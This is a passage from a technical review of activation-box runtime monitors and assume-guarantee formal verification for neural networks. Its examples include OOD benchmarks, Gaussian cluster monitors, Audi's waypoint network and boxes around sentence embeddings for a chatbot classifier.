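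### Familiar objects in the OOD images

Tests of this kind usually treat every object the detector reports in an OOD image as unfamiliar. If the image contains a familiar object that nobody noticed, a monitor that correctly accepts it is marked wrong. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) gives an example from a test where bottles are a familiar class, but one of the supposedly OOD photographs plainly shows a bottle, so the detector's correct answer counts as an error.

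The size of this effect depends on how many familiar objects are hidden in the test set. Suppose they make up a share $q$ of the objects, and the monitor accepts a share $a$ of them. If it accepts a share $f$ of the truly unfamiliar objects, the measured error is

$$(1-q)f + qa.$$

With $q$ = 3% and $a$ = 95%, BAM's average of 5.4% on KITTI would correspond to a true error of 2.6%, about half the measured value. Its average of 32.7% on BDD100K would fall only to 30.8%. Hidden familiar objects therefore distort low error rates most. They would hardly change the difference between BAM and VOS if both accept these objects equally often.

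The measured errors also give an upper bound on how common such objects are. With ResNet-50 trained on KITTI, BAM accepted 1.63% of the objects in OpenImages. If BAM accepts 95% of familiar objects, at most 1.7% of the OpenImages objects can be familiar. The share could be higher if BAM often rejects familiar objects because the photograph looks unlike a KITTI street scene.

Wu and colleagues manually removed the PASCAL VOC images that contained familiar objects. Both monitors still had their highest error on this set with every backbone. Unless the manual check missed many familiar objects, most of these errors are real detection failures.

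### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A monitor scores well on OOD tests by rejecting any unfamiliar image, even one that the network classifies correctly. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* that a safety monitor should detect wrong predictions instead. It should warn if the network misclassifies an ordinary photograph, but not if the network recognises a car in a blurred one. They call an input that leads to a wrong prediction "out of model scope".

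Their monitor combines boxes with the earlier Gaussian monitor by Hashemi and others, which bounds each neuron around its mean. The Gaussian monitor is less sensitive to outliers than a tight box, but it has only one set of intervals per class. The combined monitor works as follows:

1. It takes the values before the activation function for correctly classified images and divides those of each class into clusters with k-means.
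2. For each neuron in each cluster, it fits a Gaussian distribution and computes an interval that should contain about 95% of the values.
3. For a new image, it finds the closest cluster centres and counts how many neurons lie inside the intervals of those clusters.
4. It issues a warning if the count is below a threshold.

Hashemi and colleagues set the threshold so that 90% of correctly classified familiar images caused no alarm. For this step, they used images that had played no part in the clustering or the intervals. The table gives the share of wrong predictions that each monitor detected, in percent:

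| Monitor | CIFAR-10, original images | CIFAR-10, blurred | Traffic signs, original images | Traffic signs, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, last hidden layer | 5.20 | 2.53 | 21.65 | 20.82 |
| Gaussian, second-to-last hidden layer | 10.82 | 4.97 | 41.13 | 28.72 |
| Combined, three clusters, last hidden layer | 21.71 | 17.02 | 49.93 | 38.68 |

A monitor that rejected 10% of images at random would also detect 10% of the errors. On the original CIFAR-10 images, the better Gaussian monitor was therefore close to chance, and the other was worse than chance. A single interval that covers two groups of correct predictions also covers the gap between them, and wrong predictions may fall into that gap, as in the toy network of Wu and colleagues.

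Clustering roughly doubled the detection rate on CIFAR-10, but the combined monitor still missed 78% of the errors. At these rates, if a network classified 900 of 1,000 images correctly, the monitor would raise 90 false alarms and detect about 22 of the 100 errors, so about four out of five alarms would be false.

Hashemi and colleagues also fitted each class with a multivariate Gaussian, which represents correlations between neurons directly. Without clustering, it detected 24.21% of the errors on the original CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the combined monitor. Dividing each class into three clusters reduced the detection rate to 16.20%. This may be because the multivariate Gaussian already captures much of what the clusters add, and each cluster has less data for estimating the correlations.

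Using only the quarter of neurons that most influenced the class scores, the combined monitor still detected 19.59% of the errors on the original CIFAR-10 images, compared with 21.71% when it used all of them. The loss was larger for some kinds of input, such as CIFAR-100 images, where the rate fell from 20% to 12%.

These comparisons leave out the plain box monitor, because Hashemi and others had earlier found the Gaussian monitor to be at least as good. The results are evidence that clusters help Gaussian intervals, but they don't show whether combining the two is better than using plain boxes.

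### An outside test of the original boxes

In *SENA* (2023), Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues tested the original box monitor in 38 experiments, again judging it by how well it detected the network's wrong predictions. They compared it with their own SENA method, which measures the average distance to a selection of typical training vectors. The other methods used the largest softmax probability, the largest raw output, or the energy, a score computed from all the raw outputs.

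Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient between alarms and errors, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for random alarms. The table averages the published coefficients for each kind of test. Altered images had changes such as blur, rotation or stronger contrast, and adversarial images had changes designed to mislead the network.

| Test | Boxes | Softmax | Largest raw output | Energy | SENA |
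|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes (16 experiments) | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Altered images (16) | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Adversarial images (6) | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

This result is good evidence for the boxes in one respect, because the SENA paper promotes a competing method. The result is much more favourable to boxes than the 2021 benchmark with the same first author, which reduced the activations to two dimensions. The SENA paper does not describe such a step.

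However, the choice of thresholds helped the boxes. Ferreira and colleagues allowed no tuning on test data, so they set the thresholds for the softmax, raw-output and energy methods on the training images, while the boxes needed no such threshold. A network makes few errors on its training images, which makes it hard to find a threshold that suits new ones. The results therefore favour boxes when a designer has only training data, but they do not show that boxes would still outperform the other methods if those had well-chosen thresholds.

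Ferreira and colleagues report that the boxes and SENA both raised a very large number of false alarms on altered images. The boxes still had the highest average coefficient because the other methods missed so many errors. But the test used alterations strong enough to make the network unreliable, and a monitor that raises too many alarms does better when errors are common. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of wrong predictions and 40% of correct ones. If half of the predictions are wrong, 69% of its alarms are justified. If only 5% are wrong, the share falls to 11%.

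## Using the boxes as assumptions in formal verification

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that no input from a given set leads to a forbidden output. The programs that do this, called verifiers, need the set as a list of constraints. An anomaly score ranks inputs, but a box also sets explicit limits on the feature vectors inside it, and these limits can serve as the constraints. An engineer can therefore try to prove a property of all the vectors in the box at once, even though there are infinitely many.

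An engineer can write these constraints down directly for a controller that reads a few sensors. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio et al., 2025) cites the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu, whose ten properties limit quantities such as speed and distance. For example, if another aircraft is dangerously close, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". But nobody can state in terms of pixel values which images show a road. Boxes learned from training data instead describe the familiar inputs by their features.

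Any threshold on an anomaly score also defines a set of accepted vectors, but the set's boundary may be curved, as with Mahalanobis ellipsoids. A box is defined by linear inequalities, which are easier to handle. According to *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), all verifiers support boxes, but most leading ones do not support zonotopes, which are more precise shapes with slanted faces.

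### Splitting the network at the monitored layer

Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature vector of input $x$ at the monitored layer, and let $g$ stand for all the layers after it. The network's output is then $g(\phi(x))$. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues pose the verification problem for $g$ alone. The verifier looks for a vector $v$ such that

$$l_i \le v_i \le u_i \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad g(v) \in R,$$

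where $R$ is the set of unsafe outputs. This is much easier than verifying the whole network, because the verifier can ignore the pixels and all the early layers. If no such vector exists, every vector in the box leads to a safe output.

This approach is called assume-guarantee verification. The proof assumes that the feature vector lies in the box, and the monitor checks that assumption for each new input. The argument for a single input has three premises:

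1. Every vector in the box gives a safe output when $g$ is applied to it. The verifier proves this before deployment.
2. The feature vector of the current input lies in the box. The monitor checks this at run time.
3. The deployed network computes its output by applying the same $g$ to that feature vector.

It follows that the output for the current input is safe.

The second premise requires the monitor and the verifier to use the same region. If the designer adds a margin, the proof has to cover the wider box. A monitor that lets even one coordinate fall outside its interval breaks the argument, because that coordinate could take any value. A limit on how far features can fall outside the box is easier to accommodate, since it enlarges each box to a bounded convex shape that a verifier can describe with linear inequalities. If a class has several boxes, the verifier can check each one separately,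 and the system can rely on the proof only in the boxes that passed.

The third premise requires the feature vector to contain everything that the later layers use. Residual networks have shortcuts that bypass some layers, so the designer has to split such a network where the shortcuts have rejoined the main path. The summaries in BBAS do not meet this requirement, because a channel's minimum, maximum and activation fraction do not determine what the next layer computes. A proof would need additional boxes around the raw activations. If the verifier assumes exact arithmetic, its computations also differ from those of the deployed network, which rounds its results.

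The proof covers every vector in the box, whether or not the input is in-distribution. If an image of an unknown object produces a vector inside the box, the monitor fails to flag it, but the output still has the proven property. If the monitor rejects an ordinary input, the guarantee does not apply, so the system needs a safe fallback for rejected inputs. Empty space in the box can prevent the verifier from finding a proof, though any proof it does find is still valid.

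The proof also doesn't show that the network's output is correct. Even if the network provably never recommends a sharp left turn for any vector in the box, going straight could still be wrong. Checking that would require the true position of the road, and Cheng and colleagues point out that a perception system has no such ground truth at run time.

### A proof that fails at a corner

The box for class A in the two-class example network is [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. Suppose the rest of the network computes a single output, $v_1 - v_2$, which must not exceed 0.05.

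| Feature vector | Origin | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.45) | Training | −0.15 |
| (0.38, 0.51) | Training | −0.13 |
| (0.4, 0.48) | Training | −0.08 |
| (0.52, 0.48) | Training | 0.04 |
| (0.52, 0.45) | Corner of the box | 0.07 |

All four training vectors meet the requirement, but the proof fails. A linear output reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. Here, that corner combines the highest $v_1$ with the lowest $v_2$, a pair of values that no training input had.

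A proof can fail even when the network cannot produce the unsafe output, since there may be no input that reaches the corner. In this network, the input (0.133, 0.683) does reach it, giving almost exactly (0.52, 0.45), so a monitor that checks only the box would accept an input that violates the requirement.

The designer can repair the proof by recording the largest value of $v_1 - v_2$ in the training data, 0.04, and adding the constraint $v_1 - v_2 \le 0.04$. This removes the corner, and every remaining vector meets the requirement. The monitor must also check the new constraint. Otherwise the proof would rely on an assumption that was never checked for the current input, and the monitor would still accept the unsafe input above.

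There are other possible repairs, but each has a drawback:

- **Splitting the box.** One box around the first three training vectors has a maximum output of −0.05. The fourth vector gets its own box, which is a single point and will reject almost every new input.
- **Moving a face.** Lowering the upper bound of $v_1$ to 0.5 brings the maximum output to exactly 0.05, but the monitor then rejects the fourth training vector.
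- **Retraining the later layers.** Flinkow and colleagues describe a training method that repeatedly searches a box for the worst violation and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the designer freezes the layers up to the monitored one, the boxes stay valid. The search is only approximate, so the verifier still has to check the result.

In this small example, the added constraint applies to the output, so the monitor could check the output directly and no proof would be needed. In larger networks too, if the requirement concerns only the current output, a simple run-time check can catch every violation, and it will reject fewer inputs than a box. The advantage of a proof is that, before deployment, engineers know that no accepted input can cause a violation, or can use a failed proof to find and correct a weakness in the network.

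### The Audi waypoint network

The 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues applied assume-guarantee verification to Audi's waypoint network, a standby system that works directly from camera images.

One property to be proved was that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. The steering condition is easy to write as linear inequalities, but the road condition is not. Cheng and colleagues therefore used images labelled by people to train a small classifier that detects right bends from the late-layer activations. The verifier then searched for an activation vector for which this classifier detected a right bend and the main network suggested steering far left.

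They considered three sets of vectors for this search. The first contains every possible combination of activations. A proof over this set holds without a monitor, but the set is far too large to be useful. The second contains all the activations that any image could produce, calculated by passing bounds through the early layers. This also needs no monitor, but starting from all possible pixel values always led to counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture. The third is the range of activations in the training data. It is smaller, but a proof over it holds only while a monitor confirms that activations stay within that range. The data came from a section of the German A9 motorway, with variations in weather and lane.

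The late layers contained only ReLU and batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts values, so Cheng and colleagues could translate the problem exactly into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the usual translation, each ReLU neuron has a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Narrow boxes simplify the search because a neuron whose sum cannot be negative anywhere in the box is always on and needs no such variable.

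They proved the property about steering far left for inputs that the monitor accepts. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and they suspect that the main cause is a limitation of the network. An overly large region could also explain the failure, since their boxes were often too loose for a proof. The study gives only these two examples, so it does not show how often the approach works.

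The additional classifier is a weak point because the proof does not cover images in which it fails to recognise a right bend. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows the condition but the classifier misses it. They conclude that the guarantee holds with probability $1-\gamma$, provided that the network's output is safe for any training images the classifier misses. Suppose 20% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses 5% of those. Then γ is 1%, and the guarantee holds for 99% of all images, but for only 95% of the images with a right bend. False detections are less serious because they only give the verifier more vectors to rule out. This can prevent a proof from succeeding, but it cannot make a successful proof invalid.

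For traffic in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance, so Cheng and colleagues could not prove properties that depended on it.

### The accepted region in input space

A proof at the monitored layer applies to all inputs whose feature vectors lie in the box. In the two-class network, the inputs that map into the box for class A form a parallelogram with corners at about (0.50, 0.50), (0.63, 0.53), (0.27, 0.72) and (0.13, 0.68). The last corner is the input that caused the unsafe output.

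The box for class B behaves differently because one of its bounds is zero. The input (201, −100) produces sums of −120.2 and 0.3, which become (0, 0.3) after ReLU. A training input produces the same vector, so the monitor accepts (201, −100) even though it is hundreds of times larger than any input in the training set. The accepted region extends infinitely far in this direction. If the monitor bounds the values before ReLU, the first coordinate must lie in [−0.08, 0.04], and the region becomes a parallelogram again.

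Yahiaoui and colleagues analyse the general case for a fully connected ReLU network. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, each value in the network is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The bounds of the box then become linear inequalities on the input, and the inputs that satisfy them form a convex region with flat faces. If the region is bounded, it is a polytope, which generalises a polygon to any number of dimensions.

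Each combination of on and off neurons gives at most one polytope, so there are at most $2^n$ pieces when $n$ coordinates can fall on either side of zero. In the box for class B before ReLU, only the first coordinate crosses zero, which divides the parallelogram into two pieces. The number is usually much lower than $2^n$ because many combinations are impossible. Yahiaoui and colleagues cite research finding that the number of linear regions in typical networks grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, not exponentially.

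This result depends on several conditions:

- The box bounds the values before ReLU and does not normalise them.
- It includes every hidden neuron in the network. If it covers only a late layer, the earlier neurons can switch freely, so there may be more than $2^n$ pieces, and some may be unbounded.
- The weight matrix of the first layer has a rank equal to the number of input values, which means that any change to the input changes at least one sum in that layer.

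Yahiaoui and colleagues consider the rank condition almost always true, because the first layer often has many more neurons than there are inputs. But networks that classify images can have fewer first-layer neurons than inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a first layer with 300 neurons leaves at least 484 independent directions in which the image can change without changing any of the network's activations. The fixed range of pixel values keeps the images bounded, but no box on the activations can restrict these changes.

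Yahiaoui and colleagues recommend clustering the training inputs of fully connected networks by their on/off patterns to keep the number of pieces small. Inputs in the same cluster differ in only a few neurons, so the box around them crosses fewer boundaries. The BBAS version for image networks does not produce polytopes, because dividing a vector by its length makes the boundaries curved.

### Boxes around sentence embeddings

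Language systems split naturally into a large model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small classifier that uses the embedding to decide what the sentence is about. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) verify only the classifier in *ANTONIO*. They note that the base version of the language model BERT has about 110 million parameters, while the best verifier could handle networks with a few hundred thousand nodes.

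One example is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is a machine, since some laws require it to answer truthfully. The R-U-A-Robot data set contains many ways of asking this question, along with other sentences. If a box around the embeddings of these questions is verified, the classifier is guaranteed to recognise every sentence whose embedding falls inside it. A monitor could check whether each incoming sentence's embedding is in the box.

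Most points in the embedding space do not correspond to any sentence, so a box may be easy to verify and still be useless because no new sentence falls inside it. Casadio and colleagues (2024) measured both how easily boxes could be verified and how often new sentences fell inside them, using a classifier with 30 inputs. They used two data sets, R-U-A-Robot, which contains questions about being a robot, and a set of medical queries. They created new sentences by altering the original ones, for example by introducing typing errors or by deleting, repeating and reordering words. This produced 144,500 sentences for R-U-A-Robot and 11,209 for the medical data.

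They compared small cubes around each original sentence with a single large box around all of them, shrunk to exclude sentences of the other class. They rotated all the boxes to fit the data better.

| Data and region | Number of boxes | Boxes verified | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, cubes of ±0.005 | 3,400 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions, cubes of ±0.05 | 3,400 | 0% | 38.47% |
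| Robot questions, one large box | 1 | 0% | 50.91% |
| Medical queries, cubes of ±0.005 | 989 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries, cubes of ±0.05 | 989 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries, one large box | 1 | 0% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes were easy to verify but contained only 10 of the 11,209 new medical sentences. Making the cubes ten times wider increased their volume by a factor of $10^{30}$, and almost none could then be verified. With clustering, which gave 50 to 250 boxes per data set, the verifier still succeeded on at most 4.08% of the boxes. The table may overstate how many new questions even the larger regions contain, because the test sentences were variations of the ones used to build the boxes.

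A better approach is to choose the points around which to draw each box by their meaning. In *ANTONIO*, Casadio and colleagues drew one box around each sentence together with several altered versions of it. They also trained classifiers on the worst points that they could find within different kinds of box. The table shows the percentage of boxes around word-level alterations that two verifiers could prove safe:

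| Classifier | Marabou | ERAN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.69 | 1.80 |
| Trained on cubes of ±0.05 | 41.93 | 10.16 |
| Trained on boxes of character changes | 41.93 | 8.97 |
| Trained on boxes of word changes | 45.12 | 10.75 |

Training raised the share of verified boxes about fourfold with Marabou, but more than half still could not be verified. The choice of verifier mattered just as much. ERAN used approximations that can make a safe box look unsafe, while Marabou uses an exact search. The figures for cubes and large boxes in the previous table came from ERAN, so an exact verifier might have proved more of them. *ANTONIO* does not report how many new sentences the boxes around altered sentences contain. According to the 2024 study by Casadio and colleagues, such boxes are easier to verify and more likely to contain new sentences than boxes drawn without regard to meaning.

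Shrinking a box removes known sentences of the other class, but close variants may remain inside. A proof can therefore also fail because the classifier is right: if it correctly assigns such a variant to the other class, no verifier can prove that it assigns the whole box to one class.

The opposite error, including inputs that the box should exclude, is more dangerous. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a verified box contained this sentence's embedding, the proof would guarantee that the classifier misclassifies it.
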